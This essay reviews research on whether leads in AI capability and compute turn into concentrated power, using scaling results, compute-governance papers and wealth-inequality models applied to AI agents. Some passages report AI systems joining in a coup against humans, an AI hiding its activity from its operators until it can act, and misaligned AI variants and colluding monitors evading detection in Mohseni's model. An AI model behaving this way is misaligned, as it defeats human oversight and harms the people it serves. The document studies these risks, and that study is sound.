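Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons to think loss is a fair guide to capability. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores rise along an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so a gap in scores opens slowly, widens and then closes. The gap closes partly because the test caps scores at 100%, and the curve they fitted levels off at about 80%.

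The leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require getting several steps right in a row, because small differences per step compound. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time, while a model at 90% completes it about 12% of the time. Agents mostly do tasks of this kind, so convergence on single questions may be weak evidence of convergence on agents' tasks.

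The paper also calculates how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. The smaller the gap in loss, the more text it takes. With a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak of the gap and about 30 after ten years. Thirty tokens is only a sentence or two, so by this test the models are still easy to tell apart in year ten, though a human reader would need many more tokens.

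### What the data on cheap models show

Most people only want to run a model, not train one. For a user with a fixed budget for this, Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap to close much faster. They assume that the model size such a user can afford grows ninefold a year. A model ten times as large corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute, so the user's gap to the best available model soon falls to zero. This result depends on someone making the best models, or smaller copies of them, available to run.

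The data on prices fit this prediction. By May 2025, the best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best model overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same test. This shows that ordinary users can buy something close to the best, which narrows the gap between agents whose owners have different budgets. It doesn't show that a poor developer can train a competitive model, because a wealthy developer may have trained the cheap one, perhaps by distillation from an expensive model.

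The evidence on training is much weaker. Companies rarely publish their training budgets, so the researchers used parameter count as a rough substitute and tracked models with about seven billion parameters. They call the results inconclusive, but tentatively say the gap between these models and the best ones is constant or growing. In their theory the gap peaks around 2027, but in the data it was largest in 2023 and 2024. The central claim, that a fixed training budget eventually buys nearly the same capability, therefore rests mostly on the formula.

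### When a small gap matters

The formula describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Returns diminish because there is only so much to learn from that text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, has no such obvious limit. Neither does training on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their results apply to either method, which is a large exception because developers already use both.

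A tiny difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in one skill. Few sentences involve arithmetic, for example, so a model that learns to add barely improves its average loss, even though it can now do something its rival can't.

Contests are another exception. A sprinter who is 1% faster than everyone else may win nearly every race, and an AI competing against another can look for situations that its opponent handles badly. A competitor with exponentially growing compute might therefore keep pulling away. The researchers add that returns may diminish here too as both sides approach perfect play. That limit matters in a board game, but nobody knows how far away perfect play is in business, hacking or war.

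Even if the formula is right, the leader has a large advantage for several years. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that trusted organisations could use this period to learn how to make powerful models safe before everyone has them. They also warn that small groups could use it to gain power and influence, which might outlast the gap in capability.

### Coalitions against a leader

Kokotajlo described, and then attacked, a view that included the expectation that coalitions would form against any project that got too far ahead. Similarly, in international politics, weaker states may ally against the strongest one to keep the balance of power.

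Suppose a leader has 40% of the relevant resources and six followers have 10% each. If the followers pool everything, they have 60%. They can lose a quarter of that to disagreement and duplicated work and still have more than the leader, with 45%. If they lose a third, the two sides are equal. If one follower changes sides, each side has 50% before any losses. A coalition can therefore restrain a leader that holds well under half the total, but it can't lose much to waste or defection.

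Weaker parties can also hurt a leader by refusing to trade with it. Kokotajlo had imagined that the Germany of 1939, transported back to 1910, could have conquered the world. A commenter objected that the economy of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel for its tanks. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before the fuel ran out, or adapted its economy within a year or two. The AI industry has similar dependencies. For example, Anthropic relies on SpaceX's data centres, and chip-makers rely on ASML. A small party that controls something essential can have disproportionate influence over a leader, at least until the leader finds a substitute.

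A government can also tax a company that gets too powerful, bring an antitrust case against it or nationalise it, and the company's rivals can lobby for any of these. Countries have no comparable authority above them. An AI agent can't go to court, so it depends on its owner to complain or on the marketplace operator to enforce the rules.

Coalitions are hard to hold together, though. Each member would prefer that the others give up trade with the leader, and the leader can offer any member a better deal to leave. Kokotajlo pointed out that the second to tenth most powerful countries could gang up on the first, but usually don't. He expected AI projects to form two or three alliances of similar strength. That would stop a single project from dominating, but it wouldn't do much for the weaker members of each alliance, who would depend on their strongest partner.

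Christiano doubted that opposition to a leader would need a formal alliance. He thought it would look much like the existing world economy, in which companies trade with each other because it is profitable. Such an arrangement avoids the problem of holding members to an agreement, but it also leaves the leader free to buy what the others produce.

Strong parties can use the same methods. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists ways a leading company might extend its lead, such as lobbying for regulations that make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, or attracting talent and investment because everyone knows it is ahead. In the comments, Kokotajlo also describes powerful AI systems joining together in a coup against the humans in charge. Competition between AI systems would not protect people from such a coup, because the systems would be cooperating.

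A coalition also has to form before the leader acts. Yudkowsky argues, in his discussion with Christiano, that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait to avoid getting caught, while one able to hide everything would act. If he is right, the AI would look harmless while it was weak enough to stop, and its rivals would have little reason to form an alliance against it.

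## The case that power follows access to compute

Once a developer publishes a method, or an employee leaks it, every rival can use it at the same time and at almost no cost. But rivals can't copy the leader's chips, and no two developers can use the same chip at the same time. So the faster methods spread, the more the relative power of developers and countries should depend on how much compute each has.

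*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes compute as a rival and excludable good. It is rival because one party's use of it prevents another's, and excludable because whoever holds a chip can shut others out by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. Published algorithms are not rival, and it is hard to stop people from using them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

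### Ten times the chips against better software

Suppose developer A has ten times as many chips as developer B, but B discovers software that gets three times as much work out of each chip. A then does about 3.3 times as much work as B. If A copies the software, it does ten times as much, and B's discovery no longer narrows the gap.

To match A, B would need software ten times as efficient as A's. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, B's threefold advantage equals about 13 months of progress, and a tenfold advantage about 27 months. B would therefore have to stay more than two years ahead in software and keep its methods secret all that time. After the methods spread, A's lead stays at ten to one unless the ratio of chips changes. On this view, a lead compounds only if the leader keeps gaining compute faster than the follower.

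Real software differences can be much larger than threefold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analyses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It finds that, among smaller models, some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. With that advantage and a tenth of A's chips, B would do about six times as much work as A.

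The same study attributes 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute. The compute behind frontier models grew about 5,000-fold over the period, so it was likely to explain most of the improvement. The finding is weaker evidence about differences between two rivals who train models in the same month with similar budgets.

Cheaper training doesn't remove the advantage of having more compute. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of such a drop. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and a developer who still has $1,000 to spend can train a better model than before (the performance effect).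 If everyone benefits equally from the new efficiency, the biggest spender stays ahead and discovers each new capability first.

Like Gundlach and colleagues, Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up when performance has a ceiling. For instance, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. The two groups disagree more about how many important tasks have such a ceiling than about the arithmetic.

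### Copies, speed and quality

A party with more compute can run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, or use a better model. Extra chips make it easy to run more copies, because the copies don't have to wait for each other. Extra chips do less to speed up a single copy, since a language model normally writes its answer one token after another. A better model may require a new training run or more compute for every answer.

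Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open-weight models. Whoever controls the chips has to trade off the number of agents against their quality.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates the number at about seven million, by comparing the tokens that AI systems process each day with the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing at work. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace any seven million people.

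Extra copies of a model help most when a job divides into separate pieces. Ten times as many agents can check a million invoices in about a tenth of the time. Extra copies also help when a model sometimes succeeds and someone can recognise success. If a model solves a programming problem on 10% of its attempts, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of including at least one solution, which a test program can pick out. More attempts don't help if the model never solves the problem.

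If there is no way to check the answers, the copies could vote. When 11 copies independently answer a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each copy has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore lowers accuracy when each copy is wrong more often than right. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less. *Agentic Inequality* cites research in which several limited agents outperformed a more advanced one, particularly when they used different models, prompts or tools. Adding very similar agents brought sharply diminishing returns.

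Letting the copies talk to each other helps less than one might expect. Researchers often compare a team of agents with a single answer from one model, which gives the team far more compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra compute. The team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its advantage disappeared once the lone model could also make several attempts. On average, teams scored about four percentage points lower than lone models that could make several attempts or had a matched budget.

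One of the nine studies covers 14 pairings of models and tests. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The debate also used more tokens than the vote, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, two rounds of debate among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, if the question is as long as an answer.

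Agents that have all read the same question have no new evidence to give each other. They can prompt each other to reconsider, but a lone model can also reconsider its own answer. Debate can even lower accuracy. If each round corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, the group's accuracy moves towards 75%, even if it started at 90%.

Teams have an advantage when their members know different things. Suppose three agents have each seen a different flip of a fair coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. They need all three results to answer, because any two leave the odds at 50-50. A company whose agents have access to different customers, databases or laboratories might therefore gain more from extra agents than a company that runs the same prompt many times.

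### How often more compute wins

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how compute affects results in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, and had them play each other. He rated them on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

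Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until play was close to perfect. Jones wrote that a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the time. His slope implies a slightly higher win rate of 70%, because doubling compute adds about 150 points.

In a toy model that Jones credits to Christiano, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent wins exactly two-thirds of the time.

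| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's win rate in the toy model | Leader's win rate at 500 Elo per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 70% |
| 3.3 | 77% | 82% |
| 10 | 91% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.7% |

If contests between A and B worked like the toy model, A would win 77% of them while B kept its better software and 91% after the software spread. B would still win some contests despite having much less compute. That could be enough for a party that needs only one success, such as a hacker looking for a way into a network, but not for one that has to win every time.

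Hex is a small game with clear rules, though. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports a similar relationship in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, but larger networks sometimes played worse in checkers and Oware. Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, and it might fail in business or war.

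Jones also found that compute spent on training could replace compute spent during play. With ten times as much training compute, a network could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search per move. This favours a party with enough chips for a large training run, because it trains the network once and then needs less compute for every copy it runs.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language-model agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 14 open-ended problems closer to practical work, such as making programs run faster on graphics chips. Each agent could use up to 100 million tokens per problem. The researchers rated the agents' best solutions at different budgets and compared them with starting afresh many times and keeping the best attempt. They proved that fresh starts gain 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, as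 in the random-number model.

At small budgets, several agents improved faster by building on their earlier work than they would have by starting fresh. By the largest budgets, all four would have gained more from fresh starts. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and finds it hard to abandon.

How an agent uses its compute can therefore matter as much as how much it has. On a puzzle about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three separate sessions and kept the best result. This beat a single long session by 264 points, as much as fresh starts would gain from 4.6 times the compute. The result comes from one puzzle and one model, but the method helps more than B's threefold advantage in software and is very easy to copy.

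On the same puzzle, more compute made up for worse software. Two programs used the same model, and one led by more than 300 rating points at about 100,000 tokens, but the other had caught up by roughly a million. But compute did not overcome every difference. In a programming contest, the agents stopped improving much within their runs of up to three days, while the ten best human contestants kept learning and eventually overtook them. These ratings compare scores on a fixed task, so they don't measure what happens when an opponent adapts.

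### Who decides how much an agent can use

Having access to compute can mean anything from owning a data centre to using a free chatbot until it reaches its daily limit.

| Level of access | What it allows | Who can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | Training and running any model the owner has | Chip-makers and governments, mainly before the sale |
| Renting chips | The same, while the contract lasts | The cloud company and the governments that regulate it |
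| Buying use of a model | Running the developer's model under its terms | The developer, through prices, limits and updates |
| Rationed use | Running a model up to a fixed allowance | Whoever sets the allowance, such as a developer or employer |

A company that cannot buy advanced chips can sometimes use them remotely. American export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips. But *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the AI company Anthropic, cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. The law covers chip sales but not remote access. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

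An open-weight model frees its users from the developer's terms, but they have to find the chips and engineers to run it. Users who buy access from a developer avoid that expense, but the developer can change the model, raise the price or end the service.

An agent normally owns no compute. Its principal, the person or organisation it works for, pays for the compute, and a provider supplies it. Either can stop the agent. If one agent gets a hundred attempts at a task and another gets only one because of what their principals can pay, the difference in power is between the principals. An agent that could hold money and rent its own servers would be less dependent, but the company renting them out could still switch the agent off.

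Compute also doesn't give an agent permission to act, and an agent that can compare every price on the internet is of little use if shops can block it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) describes how websites block agents even when they are working for legitimate customers. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user.

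Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Platforms could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only as much as necessary. The proposal would give agents and their users more power against platforms, but it would not reduce their dependence on whoever supplies the compute.

### Proposals for baseline access

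*Agentic Inequality* divides differences between users into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, skill and whether a company offers one in their country. Quality includes intelligence, reliability and access to tools. Quantity is how many agents the user can run. These gaps can change independently. For example, cheaper models could narrow the gap in intelligence while a few platforms still control which agents can use the best tools.

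People with few alternatives might also depend most on their agents. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has more to lose if a legal agent makes a mistake or its provider withdraws it. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that AI could compound incumbents' advantages if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents. The warning may still be right even though OpenAI sells such agents and has a commercial reason to favour wide access.

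Several proposals would give everyone a minimum level of access to AI resources. The National AI Research Resource, an American plan described in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would offer computing power and data through a shared portal, partly to widen the range of people who can do AI research. *Agentic Inequality* discusses "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a useful agent. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. *Agentic Inequality* also warns that relying on a single provider could weaken competition, and that redistributing compute could take it away from large projects that benefit society.

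Giving everyone a minimum amount of compute helps more with some tasks than others. Suppose one user has 100 units of compute and another has 1, and a government gives each of them 10 more. The ratio falls from 100 to 10, although the difference is still 99 units. The second user may now have enough to fill in a tax return or challenge an unfair bill, which might have been impossible before. But in a direct contest that works like the random-number model, her chance of winning rises only from 1% to 9%.

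### Anthropic's case for a national lead

Anthropic applies the compute argument to countries in a paper that describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and holds a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, the United States has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

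The paper cites an estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects this lead to produce better software too, because finding better algorithms requires experiments, which need chips. It writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". If so, a country in B's position could not count on better software to make up for having fewer chips.

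Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants to restrict, and action against distillation would protect the models it sells. Chinese models are also already close to American ones, which needs explaining if compute matters so much. The paper attributes this to Chinese talent, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. A country with nearly equal models may still lack the chips to run as many copies of them.

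The strongest objection is that a lead in models may not last long enough to become a lead in power. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out that armies and economies take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology. Electricity changed armed forces gradually, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a lead of 12 to 24 months would end long before most of AI's benefits arrived, and the country that adopted AI more widely might gain more than the one that invented it.

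Anthropic expects governments to put new military capabilities into use within weeks. Ding accepts that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, but he doubts that organisations could keep up. He mentions a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand, but who for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. One of his readers replied that he doesn't take the possibility of very rapid improvement seriously enough. One small team is weak evidence about a whole economy or about the much better systems Anthropic has in mind.

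Ding also argues that export controls could encourage China to build its own advanced chips and supply chains, which would make later controls less effective. This risk matters little if the next two years decide the outcome, but if AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, China would have time to replace the chips it can't buy.

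## How far models of human inequality apply to AI agents

If power follows compute, and compute is for sale, then power among AI systems depends partly on who has money. Economists and physicists have modelled how wealth is distributed among people and firms for about a century, and several of their models end in extreme inequality even though everyone in them is equally clever. These models describe parties that each hold their own wealth, so they fit running agents with their own budgets, or the people and companies that own agents, better than they fit AI models, which are only files.

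### Growth by luck

In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth is random and unrelated to its size, so a firm worth $1 billion is as likely to grow by 10% in a year as a firm worth $1 million. Suppose a large group of people start with equal wealth, and each person's wealth then rises or falls at random, typically by about 10% a year. The richest 1% own about 3% of the total after 25 years, about 9% after 100 years and about 37% after 400 years. This is not compounding in the strict sense, because a rich person's wealth grows no faster on average than a poor person's. Inequality still grows because people keep their early gains and later gains multiply them.

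The economist Michał Kalecki objected to Gibrat's model in 1945 because it implies that the spread of wealth increases forever if owners live forever, according to *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017).

In 1973 the mathematician Harry Kesten analysed a version in which people also receive some income that doesn't depend on their wealth:

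next year's wealth = A × this year's wealth + B

A is a random growth factor and B is a random extra income, such as a wage or a benefit. If the average logarithm of A is below zero, a typical fortune shrinks without this extra income, and the distribution of wealth stabilizes. Some people still get very rich through a run of good years, while B keeps everyone else's wealth from shrinking to zero. At the top, wealth follows a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people with more than a given wealth *w* falls in proportion to *w*^(−α). A lower α means more inequality.

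The equations in *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) show how an annual wealth tax changes α:

α = 1 + 2 × (tax rate − average growth rate) / (yearly variation)²

Suppose fortunes vary by about 20% a year and their pre-tax returns just cover what the owners spend, so average growth before tax is zero. A 1% tax gives an α of 1.5, and the richest 1% own about 22% of the total if everyone's wealth fits the Pareto curve. A 2% tax gives an α of 2, and their share falls to 10%. A small tax has a large effect because it applies every year. The calculation leaves out tax avoidance.

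### Returns that outpace wages

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) compares the return on capital, *r*, with the growth rate of the economy, *g*. If *r* is 5% and *g* is 2%, a family that reinvests all its return becomes about 4.3 times as rich relative to the economy in 50 years. It could spend 60% of its return and still keep pace with the economy. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (2022) finds a similar condition in a model like Kesten's, where long-run inequality depends only on whether financial wealth or labour income grows faster.

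Piketty adds that the rich save more and earn higher returns. America's largest university endowments, for example, earned more per dollar than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. In his account, the gap grows until a war, a spendthrift heir or strong redistribution interrupts it.

Most economists think capital's need for workers also slows this process. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them. If owners double their capital from $100 to $200 and the return falls from 5% to 2%, their income falls from $5 to $4, while the workers, who now have more tools each, earn more. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, lists the evidence for this view. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least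 in the United States. The economist Matthew Rognlie argued that capital's share of income in 20th-century Britain and France fell when the capital stock rose, once housing is excluded and the figures are adjusted for wear and prices.

On the standard view, the scarcity of people to work with capital has kept its owners from taking everything, but AI might remove that scarcity.

### The yard sale

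In 2002 the physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed a model in which inequality comes from trade alone. At each step two traders meet and one gets a slightly better deal, as happens at a yard sale. A fair coin toss decides who wins, and the winner takes a fixed fraction of the poorer trader's wealth.

Suppose one trader has $100, the other has $900, and the stake is 20% of whatever the poorer one has. If the poorer trader wins she has $120. She then stakes $24, and if she loses she has $96. If she loses first she has $80, stakes $16, wins, and again has $96. One win and one loss cost her 4% in either order. Her average change per round in logarithmic terms is:

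½ × ln(1.2) + ½ × ln(0.8) = −0.0204

That is a loss of about 2% a round. After 100 rounds with 50 wins, she has $13. Her average across all possible outcomes is still $100, because a few very long winning streaks offset many losses. The richer trader stakes the same $20, but this is only about 2% of his wealth, so his typical loss is 0.025% a round and he can survive a much longer run of bad luck.

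In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015), Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues report their earlier proof that, in a large group, these fair trades end with one trader owning everything and a Gini coefficient of 1. The outcome depends on how the traders set the stake. If the loser instead paid 20% of his own wealth, the richer trader would risk $180 against the poorer one's $20. *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions* (2011) therefore describes the yard-sale rule as having a hidden bias towards the rich.

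A difference in skill can increase or offset the poorer trader's losses. If the richer trader wins 55% of the time, the poorer one's typical loss doubles to 4% a round. The poorer trader would have to win about 55% of the time to keep her wealth steady. The formula in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) gives this threshold for any stake size, and the threshold rises to 63% if traders stake half of the poorer one's wealth.

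In this model, skill can overturn an inherited lead, but it soon creates a new one. If the poorer trader is better at trading and wins 60% of the time, regardless of who is richer, she gains about 2% a round and draws level after roughly 80 rounds. Once she is richer, both her skill and her wealth favor her, and her opponent loses about 6% a round.

A tax stops the collapse. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) describes a version in which everyone pays the same percentage of their wealth and receives an equal share of the proceeds. If the rate is 1% a round, a trader with a third of the average wealth pays 1% of her wealth and receives the equivalent of 3%. Her net gain of 2% offsets her typical loss, so her wealth tends to stay near that level.

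Boghosian and colleagues then let the richer trader's chance of winning rise with the wealth gap between the two traders. One trader acquires a substantial fraction of the total wealth if this advantage is stronger than the redistribution, but not if it is weaker. In an earlier model, the richer trader had the same fixed advantage however small the gap, and one trader eventually took everything.

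The yard sale model leaves out production, so it fits haggling over a fixed sum better than trade that benefits both sides. A 20% stake is also very large, and with stakes of 1% the typical loss is about 400 times smaller. People would hardly notice a loss that small in a lifetime of trading, but AI agents can make thousands of trades a day.

An agent could also turn down a bad bet. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the long-run growth of wealth, an investor stakes nothing on an even-money bet with a fair coin, and 10% of her wealth if she wins 55% of the time. The trader above who only held her position would gain about half a percent a round at that stake. A poor agent that sizes its bets well can avoid much of the damage if it doesn't have to accept the stakes its richer partners offer.

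### Fame that attracts more fame

Cumulative advantage describes status rather than money. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which makes them more famous. Herbert Simon built a mathematical version in 1955, in which a writer is more likely to repeat a word the more often they have used it.

In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert applied the idea to networks such as the web. Each new page links to existing pages with a probability proportional to the number of links they already have. The 25th page to join ends up with about twice as many links as the 100th, even if it is no better. But new pages keep the early ones from taking over. As the network grows from 100 pages to 10,000, the oldest page's links increase tenfold while the total increases a hundredfold, so its share falls by 90%. *Dynamics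 of Wealth Inequality* (2018) contrasts this mechanism for growing systems with Kesten's, which works in systems that don't grow.

The leader does better when no new agents enter. Suppose two equally good agents start with one customer each, and every new customer picks an agent in proportion to its existing customers. The shares eventually settle, with the leader holding 75% on average. Which agent leads depends mostly on luck with the first few customers. If the larger agent attracts more than its proportional share of new customers, one agent ends up with nearly all of them. Reputation scores in agent marketplaces and attention on Moltbook might work this way.

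### What changes when the owners are AI agents

People die, and their heirs often divide what they leave. If each owner's fortune is split equally among three heirs, each heir in the third generation gets 1/27 of the original. The economists Herman Wold and Peter Whittle showed in 1957 how death limits inequality. In a simple version of their model, everyone starts with the same small fortune, which grows at a fixed rate until its owner dies. Fortunes then follow a Pareto distribution with an α equal to the death rate divided by the growth rate. If fortunes grow at 2% a year and 4% of owners die each year, the richest 1% own 10% of the total. If 2.5% of owners die each year, the richest 1% own about 40%. An agent has no natural lifespan and no heirs to divide its estate, which strengthens concentration and leads back to Kalecki's problem of owners who live forever.

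Developers replace their models every year or so, but an owner can transfer an old agent's money and records to its successor. If the agent's wealth disappeared with it, replacement would act like a high death rate and greatly weaken concentration. Even when wealth is transferred, replacement weakens a lead based on old technology. A system that loses 30% of its value each year keeps about a third of it after three years, so a leader has to keep investing to stay ahead.

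People also spend much of what they earn. Suppose two agents earn 5% per period, and one reinvests all of it while the other reinvests 90% and spends or gives away the rest. After 100 periods the first has grown 132-fold (1.05^100) and the second 82-fold (1.045^100), so the first has 1.6 times as much. An agent that doesn't need food, housing or holidays can save more than a person, which gives it an advantage over people and less frugal agents.

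Nobody can work more than 24 hours a day, which limits inequality because rich and poor people usually have about the same amount of labour to sell. In Kesten's equation, wages therefore belong to B, the income that doesn't depend on wealth. An agent with money can pay to run more copies of itself, so its labour income grows with its wealth and becomes part of A, the multiplier on existing wealth. An agent with no money can't run at all, so its B falls to zero unless somebody gives it compute. This change strengthens concentration because poor agents lose the income that poor people can still earn by working. Proposals for a basic allowance of compute would restore part of that income.

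Copying helps a rich agent turn money into work, but it makes a lead in skill harder to keep. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human companies become sloppy as they grow because their managers' attention is limited, whereas a company of agents can copy itself as often as it likes. If so, nothing stops the fastest-growing company from entering every profitable market. But adding very similar agents brings diminishing returns, so the post overstates how well copies scale. Rivals can also copy an agent's skills through distillation or open-weight models, which they can't do with a talented person's skills.

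The post assumes that everyone can buy the same powerful AI, so investors differ only in starting capital and luck, as in Gibrat's model. It predicts that the agents that do best early on will absorb the rest until a single company owns everything. Each shareholder's portion would depend largely on how lucky their agents were in the first few minutes. Merging increases concentration, and agents should be able to merge more easily than companies with clashing habits, while people can't merge at all. Antitrust law could still prevent these mergers.

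Heirs often squander fortunes, so stable goals help wealth last. Trammell and Patel think AI agents may find it easier than people to commit to a policy, so an agent told to save for a century might do it. They add that if everyone saves the same share and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time. A small difference in discipline can therefore outweigh a large difference in starting wealth. But developers can retrain agents and owners can give them new instructions, so today's agents are not especially reliable at carrying out long-term plans.

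How far these models apply to AI agents depends most on the law. An agent's earnings normally belong to its principal, which weakens concentration among agents, but the same processes can still concentrate wealth among their owners. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that people and AIs can both benefit from repeated trade. An agent with these rights could keep its earnings, and most of the forces described above would apply to it directly.

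### Agents that give nothing away

An agent that shares its earnings with people grows more slowly than one that keeps them, just as the agent that reinvested 90% fell behind. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) analyses how this affects a population of AI systems. In the paper, "aligned" variants leave humans a share of their resources. Misaligned variants leave humans nothing, but monitors catch some of them and confiscate part of what they have.

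Mohseni proves that misaligned variants spread whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the share that aligned variants give away. Suppose aligned variants leave 10% to humans. If monitors have a 50% chance of catching a misaligned variant and take 30% of its resources, the expected penalty is 15% and the misaligned variants die out. If misaligned variants get better at hiding and the chance of detection drops to 30%, the expected penalty is 9% and they spread.

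We can infer little about speed from this result, because the time taken depends on how long a period lasts. With a 5% growth rate, a 10% gift and no penalties, misaligned variants that start with 1% of all resources need about 960 periods to reach half. That is about 960 years if a period is a year, but less than three years if it is a day.

The danger is greater if the monitors come from the AI population itself, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. Suppose aligned variants still give away 10%, and the expected penalty is 25% when every monitor is honest. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below 60% of the population and take over if they start above it. If honest monitors catch only half as many misaligned variants, this tipping point drops to 20%.

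The main assumption is that variants spread at the expense of the others if they keep more resources. AI models don't spread this way today. Developers decide which models to run and customers decide which to pay for, so a model that benefits people often gets more copies. Mohseni counts it as a kind of penalty when a developer retires a bad model or a customer leaves it. His result is therefore best read as a warning about what happens if people lose this control or can't tell which variants to penalize.

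He also considers AI systems that don't care about people but still need them. Such a system would give people at most the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation. If it could produce 80% as much without them, they could get no more than 20% of the output. People can also demand more when they control something scarce. If only one group can supply the chips an AI needs, that group can demand a lot in return, but if several groups can supply them, competition would reduce what each could get. Control over compute therefore gives power to the people who hold it, and they may not share the benefits with everyone else.

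An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything people have. But he thinks an AI with insatiable goals would compete with people for land, energy and materials, even without a war.

### *Capital in the 22nd Century*

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about inequality among people in the past but will probably be right once machines can do every job. Robots would no longer need workers, so they would stay useful however many there were. Investment would then stop driving down returns and pushing up wages, and nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

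Capital is already spread much less evenly than income. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel expect shares and start-ups to gain more from automation than the houses that make up much of poorer families' wealth. They suggest that the Gini coefficient of income could rise to around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

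Inequality would stay at that level if everyone saved the same share, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. If some people saved more, their wealth would keep growing relative to everyone else's, as in the example of the two agents. The rich may also get better returns, because small investors can't buy into most private companies. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could reverse this trend by making it easier to value such companies or to pool small savings. They conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

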